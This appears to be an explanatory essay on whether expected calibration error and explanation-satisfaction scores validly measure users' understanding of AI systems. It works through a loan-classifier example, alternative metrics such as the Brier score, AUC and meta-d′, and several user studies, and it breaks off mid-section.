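# Do expected calibration error and explanation-satisfaction scores measure how well users understand an AI system?

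## What it means to understand an AI system, and what makes a measure of it valid

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that develops methods for explaining an AI system's outputs or workings to people. Many current systems, especially neural networks, reach their answers through calculations too large for anyone to follow, but the people who act on those answers still have to justify them to patients, customers or a court. An XAI method might list the factors that weighed most in a decision, show similar past cases, or state which change in the input would have changed the result. Researchers try to find out whether people end up understanding the system through user studies, in which participants work with the system and are scored in some way.

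Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration, which is how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right. For example, a person who gives each of 100 judgments a confidence of 70% and gets 70 of them right is well calibrated. Researchers average the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so a lower score is better. They also compute ECE for the confidence of AI models, as *Knowing What You Know* (2026) does.

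*Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman et al., 2023) defines explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they sufficiently understand the system explained to them. Researchers measure it with agree-disagree questionnaires, either their own or a published one such as Hoffman and colleagues' Explanation Satisfaction Scale.

### Mental models, and what they are models of

A mental model is a user's internal picture of how a system works, what it will do and where it fails. Google PAIR's *Mental Models*, a chapter of a guide for product designers, points out that people form one for almost everything they use. This model shapes what they expect a product to do for them.

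Suppose a bank uses a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, to decide on loans. The classifier takes an applicant's income, debts and payment history and returns "approve" or "decline", and a clerk passes the result on. Participants in real studies do similar tasks. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) lists loan approval and loan-risk prediction among the tasks that researchers in this area use. After a few weeks, the clerk may believe that the classifier penalises missed payments heavily, that it hardly reacts to small differences in income, and that it does badly with self-employed people. These beliefs are part of the clerk's mental model of the classifier, and researchers can test that model because each belief is either true or false.

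A good mental model does not have to be complete. *Measures for explainable AI* summarises a long line of psychological research which found that people's mental models are rarely complete or coherent, and that people sometimes overestimate how well they understand complicated causal systems. Asking them to spell out their understanding can correct the overestimate. The clerk's mental model needs to be right about the things the job depends on, but she may be a poor judge of whether it is.

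"Understanding the AI" can also mean understanding different things. The clerk might understand a single output, for example, that the classifier declined this applicant because of two missed payments. She might understand the explanation, meaning that she reads the bar chart on her screen correctly and knows a long red bar stands for a factor pushing towards "decline". Or she might understand the system as a whole, in which case she can say roughly what it would do with the next ten applicants and which of those decisions she should double-check.

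None of these guarantees the others. An applicant who learns that missed payments led to her rejection understands one output and may know nothing about how the classifier treats anyone else. She probably wants something narrower still. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024) describes a declined loan applicant who wants to know how to get approved. Answering her requires saying what would have to change, but not how the model works in general. Many explanation methods only approximate the calculation they describe, so a clerk who reads the bar chart perfectly can still take on its mistakes about the classifier.

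Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023), in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, note that the field still has no clear definition of understanding. They draw a further distinction, which applies to all of these objects, between comprehension, or knowing that something is the case, and "enabledness", or knowing how to do something. Both range from shallow to deep. For example, comprehension lets a clerk state that debt matters more than income, and enabledness lets the clerk tell an applicant which debt to pay off first. Buschmeier and colleagues expect the two to support each other and think deep enabledness is unlikely without any comprehension. But a test of one does not necessarily measure the other.

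### Cognitive transparency

Much of the literature describes the goal as transparency instead of understanding. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (2023) calls transparency a "suitcase word", one into which people pack several meanings. In its weakest sense, transparency is disclosure, which the bank achieves by publishing the classifier's factors and weights. *Applying Transparency in Artificial Intelligence based Personalization Systems* (2020) adds that recipients must be able to comprehend what the designers disclose, so the same document might be transparent to an auditor but not to an applicant. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (2025) ties transparency to a user's ability to understand and predict the system, and reserves its highest maturity level for measurements that involve testing with end users.

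"Cognitive transparency" is a name for this user-side property, but the term has no standard definition. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, uses it to mean how understandable users find a system's reasoning. Rehman uses the term to frame the study and gives it no questionnaire items of its own. The closest measure in the study is respondents' rating of how well they think they understand the system.

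If cognitive transparency is defined by users' experience, a clerk who is wrong about everything the classifier does but feels she understands it would have full cognitive transparency. It seems better to define the term by ability, as the degree to which users can grasp a system's behaviour and reasons. Merely having information about the system on display would not be enough. On that definition, the bank cannot establish cognitive transparency by asking the clerk how clear everything feels.

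Even the feeling of understanding does not depend on a system's design in a simple way. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) varied how transparent a robot's behaviour was and recorded how transparent people found it. Making the robot more predictable raised more than its predictability ratings, and most of the changes showed up in ratings of how explainable it seemed. So there are at least three quantities (what the designers built in, what users perceive, and what users can work out), and a study that measures one of them needs an argument to support conclusions about another.

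### What a claim of validity requires

Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the property that researchers say it measures. Nobody can observe a mental model directly, so every score for understanding relies on an inference from what people say or do. Several kinds of evidence can support or undermine that inference.

A measure's content should cover the whole property it is meant to measure. A quiz on the loan classifier that has six questions about income and none about missed payments does not cover the whole system, even if each question is fair. Subject experts can check coverage before anyone collects data.

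The score should agree with other measures of the same property. Clerks who do well on the quiz should also be better than their colleagues at predicting the classifier's next decision. Agreement is stronger evidence of validity when the two measures use different methods, since two questionnaires may agree simply because cheerful people give high marks on both.

A measure of understanding should also not correlate too strongly with measures of different properties, a requirement psychologists call discriminant validity. If a questionnaire about understanding ranks the clerks in nearly the same order as a questionnaire about trust, the researcher has little reason to think that the first questionnaire measures understanding in particular.

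The last requirement is that the score should change when the property changes. A researcher can give some clerks accurate explanations and others faulty ones, then check whether the faulty ones lower the score. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports an experiment of this type, in which people's ratings fell more gradually than their tested understanding as the explanations got worse. Experimenters can change understanding only indirectly, by changing the explanation, so they need a separate test to show that understanding changed. Without that test, a rise in satisfaction might only reflect a better-looking screen.

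A measure can meet some of these requirements without being tested against the rest. Rehman's survey is a good example, partly because Rehman is open about its limits. In May and June 2026, 342 AI users in South Korea each rated one AI system of their choice on three-item scales for understanding, trust and other perceptions. Answers to the three understanding items were consistent with one another, with a reliability coefficient (Cronbach's alpha) of 0.90. Respondents also distinguished between the scales, which Rehman checked with a ratio that compares correlations between scales with correlations within them. A value near 1 would mean that two scales are indistinguishable. The ratio was 0.64 for understanding and trust, and below the conventional limit of 0.85 for every pair of scales.

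The understanding scale passes the usual statistical checks. But no expert panel reviewed the items, and the study had no experimental manipulation. Respondents each picked their own system, and the survey did not record what kind, so there was no answer key for checking anyone's claim to understand. In this type of analysis, "convergent validity" establishes only that a scale's own items correlate with each other; it involves no second measure of the property. The data support the claim that people have a sense of understanding distinct from their trust. They do not show whether that sense is correct, and Rehman warns that users may overestimate their understanding.

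*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures for competent use of generative AI, argues that self-report questionnaires remain useful when the property being measured is subjective, for instance when a trainer wants to know how confident people feel. The problem is using the same score as evidence of proficiency. Validity depends on the conclusion drawn from a score, so one questionnaire can be a valid measure of perceived understanding but a poor measure of actual understanding.

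### What user studies actually measure

Many XAI papers have no measure of user understanding to validate, because they involve no users. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large bibliographic database and found 18,254 XAI papers. Only 253 had titles or abstracts with terms that suggested testing with people. They excluded 16 as off topic, read the other 237, and found a human evaluation in 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254.

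The 0.7% is best read as a lower bound, and the true share is probably well above it. The search looked for words such as "user" or "human" closely followed by words such as "evaluation", "test", "feedback" or "interview". It did not include "user study", the usual name in this field for such an experiment. Suh and colleagues respond to such concerns that even a tenfold error would only bring the share to 7%. But they also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one paper in five evaluated its method with users. Their finding about the papers they read is more reliable. Of the 237 that used the vocabulary of human testing, 109 contained no human test. Some of the other 128 had thin evaluations that amounted to asking people, yes or no, whether they thought the method was explainable.

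For the studies that do involve people, the most detailed recent count comes from medicine. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, analysed 82 user studies and coded what each one measured. They keep the objects of understanding apart:

- 24 studies assessed whether users understood the model's behaviour.
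- 18 assessed whether users understood the explanation.
- 6 assessed whether users understood the system's outputs.

Only two studies appear under all three headings. Trust appears in 29 studies and satisfaction in 11. The review defines each form of understanding as an ability to interpret something correctly, but the quantitative studies rely heavily on what it calls "closed questions", which include agree-disagree ratings. A study can therefore count as measuring understanding even if it only asked people whether they understood.

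The samples were also small. Of the 82 studies, 41 were purely quantitative, and 21 of those had 16 or fewer participants. With 16 people, a correlation must be at least about 0.5 to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, so a study of that size would usually miss a modest link between users' reported and demonstrated understanding.

The healthcare review does not give separate totals for self-ratings and tests. The best source for that split is an older survey of 97 user studies from leading conferences, *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022). It lists 22 studies that measured understanding of the model by self-report, for example through agreement with a statement like "I understand this decision algorithm", and 25 that set users a task with right and wrong answers. Nine did both, so 13 of the 38 studies of model understanding relied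 on self-report alone, and only nine allow a comparison between what participants believed they understood and what they could demonstrate. Rong and colleagues note that self-reported and demonstrated understanding often differ. Ten studies measured satisfaction, but only two used the Explanation Satisfaction Scale; most of the others used questions written for that study, which makes their results hard to compare.

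Other reviews suggest that the habit is widespread. In the studies of explanation interfaces that *Explanation User Interfaces* (2025) covers, researchers most often measured trust, usability, workload, perceived effectiveness and satisfaction, not tested understanding. Tests of understanding also have problems. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) reports that existing mental-model questionnaires vary widely in their items and scoring, with no shared guidelines for building them, and that multiple-choice answers can overstate understanding because people guess or merely recognise the right option.

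These habits could do harm if users can feel they understand a system better without actually understanding it better. An experiment in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) gives some reason to think they can. Participants talked with a language model and judged its behaviour, some with a display of the model's internal activity and some without. Those without the display became more confident but no more accurate.

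Suppose the bank installs a new explanation screen. A month later, its clerks' expected calibration error has fallen and their explanation-satisfaction scores have risen. Can the bank conclude from either change that the clerks now understand the classifier better?

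## What expected calibration error computes and what it leaves out

What the fall in the clerks' calibration error means depends on how researchers compute the score and on which judgments they put into it.

### How to compute it

Suppose the bank runs the classifier on 100 old loans whose outcomes it knows, and the classifier gets 80 right. A clerk, User B, looks at each decision and states how confident she is that it is right. She happens to say 90% for every right decision and 30% for every wrong one.

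To score her, a researcher sorts the 100 judgments into bins of similar confidence, for example 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. For each bin the researcher works out the average confidence and the share of decisions that were right, then takes the difference and ignores its sign. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of judgments in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

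N is the total number of judgments, n_b is the number in bin b, and the sum runs over all the bins. User B's judgments fall into two bins. The bin at 90% holds 80 judgments, all about decisions the system got right, so its gap is 1.00 − 0.90 = 0.10. The bin at 30% holds the other 20, all about decisions it got wrong, so its gap is 0.30. Her ECE is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.14, where 0 is a perfect score.

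### From weather forecasts to neural networks and back

*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) traces the idea behind ECE to 1906, when Ernest Cooke, the Government Astronomer for Western Australia, proposed that forecasters attach a number to each prediction to show how sure they were. Among the 1,951 predictions Cooke reported on, those he rated almost certain came true 98.5% of the time, compared with 78.7% for those he rated doubtful. By 1961 Adams and Adams were scoring people's confidence with a "mean absolute discrepancy score", which is the calculation now called ECE. In 1976 no measure of calibration had yet won general acceptance, and nobody knew how any of them behaved in small samples.

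Machine-learning researchers later applied the calculation to classifiers. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) credits ECE to a 2015 paper by Naeini and colleagues, and *VOLTA* (2026) credits the 2017 paper with making it popular. Guo and colleagues compared a small, early image classifier, whose average confidence was close to its accuracy, with a much deeper one that was more accurate but substantially overconfident. Their preferred remedy, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a single number before converting them into probabilities. The network gives the same answers with different confidence, so its ECE can fall a long way even though it is no better at recognising images.

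Their diagnosis applied to the networks of 2017, and *VOLTA* points to later designs that combine high accuracy with good calibration. However, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found in preregistered tests that large language models are overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. Lichtenstein and colleagues described the same pattern in people fifty years earlier.

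More recently, researchers who study people working with AI have applied ECE to human confidence again, often taking the formula from machine learning. As a result, "calibration" in this field can mean at least four different quantities.

### Whose confidence, and in what?

Expected calibration error can be computed from the model's confidence in its own outputs. A loan classifier might attach a probability of 85% to "decline", and the bank can check whether decisions with that probability are right 85% of the time. This calculation uses no data about the clerk who works with the classifier, so it doesn't measure how well she understands it. Seeing well-calibrated confidence on the screen may help her learn when to trust the classifier, but someone would have to test whether she has learned this.

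Researchers also use ECE to score users' confidence in their own answers. The clerk decides for herself whether an applicant will repay and says how sure she is. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) uses ECE this way to measure participants' "self-confidence calibration". A low score suggests that the clerk knows how good she is at judging loans, and she could get one without ever seeing the classifier. If she answers after seeing its advice, her confidence will partly depend on what she thinks of the classifier, but the score doesn't separate that from her knowledge of lending.

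User B instead stated her confidence that the AI was right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) applies ECE to judgments like these and reports a much higher error for people than for the models' own confidence. This version of ECE is more clearly connected to a user's mental model, because knowing where the classifier fails would help her score well. But a clerk with thirty years in lending may score well without that knowledge, because she knows what a bad loan looks like and could spot a colleague's bad decisions just as well as the classifier's.

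Finally, users can predict what the AI will do and state their confidence in each prediction. The clerk reads an application, predicts "approve" or "decline", and says how sure she is before seeing the output. She is right if her prediction matches the output, even when the output is a bad decision, so knowing about lending can't as easily substitute for knowing about the classifier. These judgments bear most directly on a user's mental model of the AI. But ECE still only compares the clerk's confidence with her success rate, so it can be low whatever that rate is.

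A reported calibration error of 0.12 means very little unless the paper states which of these it measured. The bank's figure has the same problem, because the bank has not said what the clerks were judging.

### Good scores without understanding

User A judges the same 100 decisions as User B and states 80% confidence every time. All his judgments fall into one bin, in which average confidence is 80% and the classifier is right 80% of the time. His ECE is therefore 0, which is better than User B's 0.14.

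But User A cannot tell which decisions are wrong. If the bank told both clerks to send doubtful cases to a supervisor, User B would send exactly the 20 wrong ones, and User A would have no reason to send one case rather than another. He lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. User B has perfect discrimination. She could also correct her confidence easily, by saying 100% where she now says 90% and 0% where she now says 30%, but no adjustment of that kind would help User A.

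It is well known that confidence can be well calibrated without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a language model that reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time. Lichtenstein and colleagues raised the same problem about people in 1976. They worried that someone in calibration training might learn to give the overall success rate as their confidence every time, which would be excellent calibration but provide no information.

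User A's 100 answers contain no more information about his beliefs than one answer would have. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* describes how researchers can also measure calibration by asking people for a single estimate of how many items they got right. The bank could have asked User A how many of the 100 decisions he thought were right, and he could have taken the answer from a notice on the wall.

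When users predict the AI's behaviour, ECE can give a better score to the user whose predictions are less accurate. User C has no idea what the classifier does. She guesses "approve" or "decline" by tossing a coin, reports 50% confidence each time, and is right half the time. Her ECE is 0, which ties for the best score among the four users. User D predicts the classifier's output correctly in 95% of cases but always reports 70% confidence. His ECE is 0.25, the worst of the four.

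This happens because accuracy enters the formula only through its difference from confidence. ECE can therefore fall because people have become more accurate or because they have changed the confidence they state. An experiment that Oskamp published in 1962, which Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, produced both kinds of improvement. Oskamp asked undergraduates to judge from personality-test profiles whether men in a hospital were psychiatric or medical patients, and to say how sure they were. He scored them by the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy, then trained two matched groups in different ways:

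- One group learned simple rules for reading the profiles. Its accuracy rose from 67% to 73%, its confidence stayed at 78%, and its calibration score fell from 0.17 to 0.10.
- The other received feedback on its calibration. Its accuracy stayed at 68%, its confidence fell from 78% to 74%, and its calibration score fell from 0.15 to 0.11.

The first group had learned something about patients, while the second had mostly learned to be less sure, but nobody could tell which was which from the calibration scores. The bank has the same problem with its clerks unless it also looks at their accuracy and confidence separately.

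ECE also ignores the sign of each gap, so underconfidence and overconfidence of the same size get the same score. User D is underconfident by 25 percentage points and has an ECE of 0.25. A clerk who says 95% and is right 70% of the time has the same ECE. User D will probably double-check too many cases, while the overconfident clerk will let mistakes through.

User D's low confidence might not reflect a mistaken belief. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, point out that apparent over- or underconfidence can be the best policy given a person's goals. If the bank punishes confident mistakes severely, a clerk who feels 95% sure may sensibly report 70%.

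### Small samples and arbitrary bins

The examples so far treat each user's accuracy as known exactly. In an experiment, researchers have to estimate it from the judgments in each bin, and there are often very few.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated clerk makes four judgments at 80% confidence, each with an 80% chance of being right. Her bin always shows a gap between confidence and accuracy, because she can only get 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of them right. She gets all four right with probability 0.41, which leaves a gap of 0.20, and three right with the same probability, which leaves a gap of 0.05. She gets two right with probability 0.15, which leaves a gap of 0.30, and the rarer outcomes have larger gaps. Weighted by probability, the gaps average about 0.16, even though her true calibration error is zero.

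Adding more bins of the same size does not help, because the formula takes absolute values, so chance deviations in different bins cannot cancel. Suppose a perfectly calibrated clerk makes 20 judgments, four each at 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95%. Her expected ECE is again about 0.16, slightly worse than User B's 0.14, which reflected real miscalibration. If her true chance of being right were 80% on all 20 judgments, and she said so each time, her expected ECE would be about 0.07. With few judgments, people tend to score worse simply because they use more of the confidence scale. An explanation that helped clerks tell strong cases from weak ones could raise their measured ECE for this reason alone.

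Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) studied this bias in classifiers in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. They simulated a perfectly calibrated model a million times, with 200 predictions each time, and scored it using a version of ECE that squares the gaps and has 15 bins of equal width. The score regularly indicated large errors, although the true error was zero. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, which suggests that a real difference between a well-calibrated group and a poorly calibrated one may look smaller than it is.

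The bias can also affect which method people choose to correct a classifier's confidence. Roelofs and colleagues tested whether choosing by ECE would give the best of three such methods for each of ten image classifiers. The usual version of ECE led to the best choice for three classifiers, and a less biased version that they developed did so for seven. They recommend bins with equal numbers of judgments over bins of equal width. They also found that an older method, which estimates the bias in each bin and subtracts it, works well.

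Wide bins can cause the opposite error. Suppose a clerk says 65% about decisions that are always right and 95% about an equal number that are right only 60% of the time. Her true error is 0.35 in both cases, and she is more confident in the decisions that are less often right. But if a single bin runs from 60% to 100%, its average confidence and average accuracy are both 80%, so her ECE is 0.

In *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, Chatterjee and Barber (2026) cite a similar example and a more general obstacle. When confidence can take any value in some range, no method can estimate ECE with guaranteed accuracy, however large the sample, unless the researcher assumes something about the data. Their alternative sorts the judgments by confidence instead of binning them, and computes an error for each: 1 minus the confidence if the judgment was right, and 0 minus the confidence if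 it was wrong. It then multiplies each error by the next one and averages the products. If people are calibrated, neighbouring errors are unrelated and the products average out to zero. If people are overconfident in some part of the scale, the errors there are negative on average, so the products of neighbouring errors tend to be positive. In expectation, the result never exceeds the true value of the version of ECE that squares the gaps.

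Studies of people avoid part of this problem. If a questionnaire offers eleven options from 0% to 100%, each option can be its own bin, so errors at different confidence levels can't cancel within a bin. But these studies still have too few judgments. Lichtenstein and colleagues simulated a person who says 20% when she should say 35% and 80% when she should say 70%. In their preliminary results, she had up to a 50% chance of appearing perfectly calibrated on a 100-item test.

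Researchers can fill their bins by pooling many participants' judgments, but calibration is a property of each individual, and pooling can hide large errors. Suppose two clerks make the same number of predictions about the classifier's output, always with 80% confidence. One is right every time and the other 60% of the time. Each has an ECE of 0.20, but the ECE of their pooled judgments is 0.

ECE also depends on which test cases the researcher chooses. Suppose the classifier is right 95% of the time in daily use, but the researcher picks cases on which it is right only 80% of the time, to get enough mistakes to study. A clerk who has correctly learned the 95% figure and applies it in the test gets an ECE of 0.15, while a newcomer who guesses 80% gets 0.

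### Scores that include discrimination

The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so lower is better. For User A, the 80 right decisions contribute (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 each and the 20 wrong ones 0.8² = 0.64 each, so his average is 0.16. For User B, the contributions are 0.01 and 0.09 and the average is 0.026, so User B now scores much better than User A.

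The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in the 1970s how to split this score into parts, which Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, write as:

Brier score = outcome variance + calibration − resolution

Outcome variance depends only on the share of judged answers that are right. That share is 80% for both users, so the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for each. Calibration resembles ECE, but it squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before taking their weighted average. Resolution measures how far accuracy at each confidence level lies from overall accuracy, and a larger value is better.

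User A has a calibration term of 0 and a resolution of 0, so the score equals the outcome variance, 0.16. User B has a calibration term of 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.3² = 0.026. Her resolution is 0.8 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.2 × (0 − 0.8)² = 0.16, the highest possible value here. Because her resolution equals the outcome variance, the two cancel and her score is 0.026.

The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that people get their best expected score by stating what they believe. ECE is not, and *Achieving well-informed decision-making in drug discovery* classes calibration errors as improper scores because they leave out refinement, which is how well the stated probabilities separate the cases. User B could lower her ECE from 0.14 to 0 by saying 80% every time and withholding what she knows about each case, but this would raise her Brier score from 0.026 to 0.16. Paying participants for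 a low ECE would therefore give them a reason to withhold information.

The total Brier score is harder to compare across systems. Someone who always says 95% about a classifier that is right 95% of the time scores about 0.05, while User A scores 0.16, even though each knows only their classifier's average accuracy. Reporting the score's three parts separately avoids this confusion.

Another option is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which measures discrimination directly. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect discrimination.

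| User | What the user does | Share right | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Says 80% for every AI decision | 80% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| B | Says 90% for right AI decisions, 30% for wrong ones | 80% | 0.14 | 0.026 | 1 |
| C | Guesses the AI's output, says 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| D | Predicts the AI's output well, says 70% | 95% | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.5 |

For A and B, "share right" is the classifier's own accuracy, and for C and D it is the accuracy of their predictions.

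Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and whose confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.71. To reduce the error rate among its remaining answers to 5%, the model has to discard 52% of its right answers. At an AUC of 0.85, it still has to discard about 28%. A clerk whose confidence separated right outputs from wrong ones equally well would face the same losses when deciding which to accept, however well calibrated she was. Yona and colleagues recommend that researchers evaluating models prioritize measures of discrimination over calibration, and the argument seems at least as strong for users who have to decide when to overrule a system.

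AUC has the reverse weakness, since it depends only on the order of the confidence ratings. Fleming and Lau imagine a person who says 90% for each right answer and 80% for each wrong one, and who is right 60% of the time. Her AUC is 1 and her ECE is 0.38. A colleague who trusted her 80% ratings would act on answers that are always wrong. AUC also fails to separate users C and D in the table, because each gives a constant confidence, although one predicts the classifier far better than the other. Neither calibration nor discrimination can replace a count of correct predictions.

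A third measure, meta-d′, accounts for how well people perform the task itself. In signal detection theory, d′ measures how well someone can tell two kinds of case apart, such as applications that the classifier will approve and ones it will decline. Someone with a d′ of zero is guessing and has no basis for knowing which guesses were right. As d′ rises, a person's confidence can better separate their right answers from their wrong ones, up to a limit that the theory gives for each d′. Meta-d′ is the d′ an ideal observer would need for their confidence to separate right from wrong answers as well as the person's does. Fleming and Lau call the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ "metacognitive efficiency". A ratio of 0.7 means that the person lost 30% of the available evidence when rating confidence.

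These measures need a lot of data, and some also depend on how easy the task is. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 of them on large existing datasets. When Rahnev lowered the confidence on right answers and raised it on wrong ones in a few per cent of the trials, all 17 scores fell, as they should. But AUC and meta-d′ also rose steeply when the task was easier. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ removed most of this effect. Without that correction, users will score well if the classifier's mistakes are glaring, even if they don't know much about the classifier.

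Low reliability was a bigger obstacle. Scores from the odd and even trials correlated at only 0.42 on average with 50 trials per person, and at 0.86 with 100. Even with 400 trials, scores from different days agreed poorly (0.42 for the ratio of meta-d′ to d′). A bank that collects 20 judgments from each clerk therefore cannot use these measures to rank its clerks. It may still be able to compare two screens by testing the same clerks on both, since Rahnev notes that low reliability matters less when researchers compare people with themselves.

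### What calibration error is good for

Most researchers who use ECE on people could fairly say they never claimed to measure understanding. *As Confidence Aligns* uses it for self-confidence, and *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) is about whether people's confidence in their own predictions is appropriate, which is worth knowing in itself. When participants in *Are You Really Sure?* disagreed with the AI, those who had gone through calibration more often chose the prediction with the higher confidence, whether it was their own or the AI's. This is a sensible rule if both confidence levels reflect how likely each prediction is to be right.

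There is also a case for ECE when the judgments concern whether the AI is right, because how often a system fails is an important fact about it. A clerk who believes that the classifier is right 99% of the time, when the true figure is 80%, is wrong about the classifier. Consistent overconfidence of that size, over enough judgments, is good evidence of a defective mental model. User A's 80% is a true belief, and he is better off having it. But a user can have a low ECE while knowing only this one fact about the system.

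Researchers can learn more from ECE by computing it separately for different kinds of case. Suppose that 80 of the 100 applicants have salaries and the classifier is right about 72 of them, or 90%. The other 20 are self-employed, and it is right about 8 of them, or 40%. User A still says 80% for everyone. His overall ECE is 0, but he is underconfident by 0.10 on the salaried applicants and overconfident by 0.40 on the self-employed, an average gap of 0.16 across all 100 applicants. A clerk who knew that the classifier was less accurate for self-employed people could say 90% for the salaried applicants and 40% for the self-employed, and her ECE would be 0 in both groups.

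## Experiments that score people with calibration error

### Rating a language model's answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, 301 people rated how likely a language model's answers were to be right. Each participant rated 40 answers. Some groups saw answers from GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 to multiple-choice exam questions, and others saw answers from GPT-4o mini to trivia questions. All three models are now old. Most answers included an explanation from the model. Participants did not see the model's own confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

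The first 122 participants read explanations in the models' default style. The other 179 read explanations that varied in length and in how sure the model sounded. The researchers used their ratings to estimate what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE of the model's confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| ECE of people, default explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
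| ECE of people, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUC of the model's confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC of people, default explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUC of people, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

With default explanations, people were less well calibrated than the models. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mostly because they were overconfident. They also had poor discrimination, rating the right answer higher only about six times in ten when given one right and one wrong answer. On the trivia questions, people's ECE was nearly as low as the model's, but they were no better than the other groups at telling right answers from wrong ones, so it helps to report both measures.

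The choice of questions also affected these scores. The researchers wanted a wide range of model confidence, so they included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of the 336 in the experiment. A participant who knew the 85% figure and gave it every time would have had an ECE of 0.22, worse than the group's 0.165. GPT-3.5 answered 63% of the full question set correctly and 55% of the selected questions. Someone who always said 63% would have had an ECE of 0.08, better than the participants and GPT-3.5 itself, even if they couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones.

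These ECE figures also describe groups, because 40 judgments per person were too few to score individuals. Errors in opposite directions may have cancelled out within a group.

The study largely avoids the problem that people may recognise a wrong answer because they know the subject. In the multiple-choice groups, participants also answered the questions themselves after seeing the model's answer. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right in 33% of cases and the model was right in 39%. So their ratings probably depended much more on how they read the explanations than on their knowledge of physics or history.

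Participants seem to have read the explanations rather superficially. Long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) made people more confident than short ones (24 to 34 words), which made them more confident than a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". But the longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements. Longer text could even improve ECE by accident. If a system is right 90% of the time and its users are 80% confident in its answers, padding the explanations until they are 90% confident would bring their ECE to 0.

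Wording also had a large effect on people's ratings, which were lowest when the explanation began with "I am not sure", higher with "I am somewhat sure" and highest with "I am sure". To estimate the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence, the researchers kept only the ratings where the two matched. For GPT-3.5, for instance, they kept ratings of "not sure" explanations when the model's confidence was at most 65%, and of "sure" explanations when it was above 75%. They chose these cut-offs to get good ECE and AUC scores on the same data, which makes the results look somewhat better than they should. But averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the scores (an ECE of 0.203 and an AUC of 0.649) were still better than with default explanations.

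This is good evidence that models should indicate when they are uncertain, but not that anyone's mental model improved. The same people, in the same session, gave both the ratings that the researchers kept and the ones they discarded. ECE fell because the remaining explanations contained better information about the model's confidence, which people repeated in their ratings.

### Learning what an AI's confidence means

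In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn how an AI's stated confidence relates to its accuracy. Each of their 200 participants completed 50 trials. In each trial, they watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, together with its confidence. They judged whether the answer was correct and immediately found out if their judgment was right. The colours always had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue.

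Each participant saw one of four simulated AIs, all of which were right half the time. One reported sensible confidence levels, one was overconfident and one was underconfident. The fourth was more likely to be right when it reported low confidence.

Participants chose only "correct" or "wrong" and did not state their own confidence, so Li and Steyvers computed ECE by comparing, at each level of the AI's confidence, how often the AI was right with how often participants judged it right. This error fell in all four groups between the first and last ten trials. Accuracy rose to between 86% and 88% in three groups, and from 42% to 69% in the group with the reversed AI.

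To describe what people had learned, Li and Steyvers fitted a model with two main quantities:

log-odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log-odds of the AI's stated confidence

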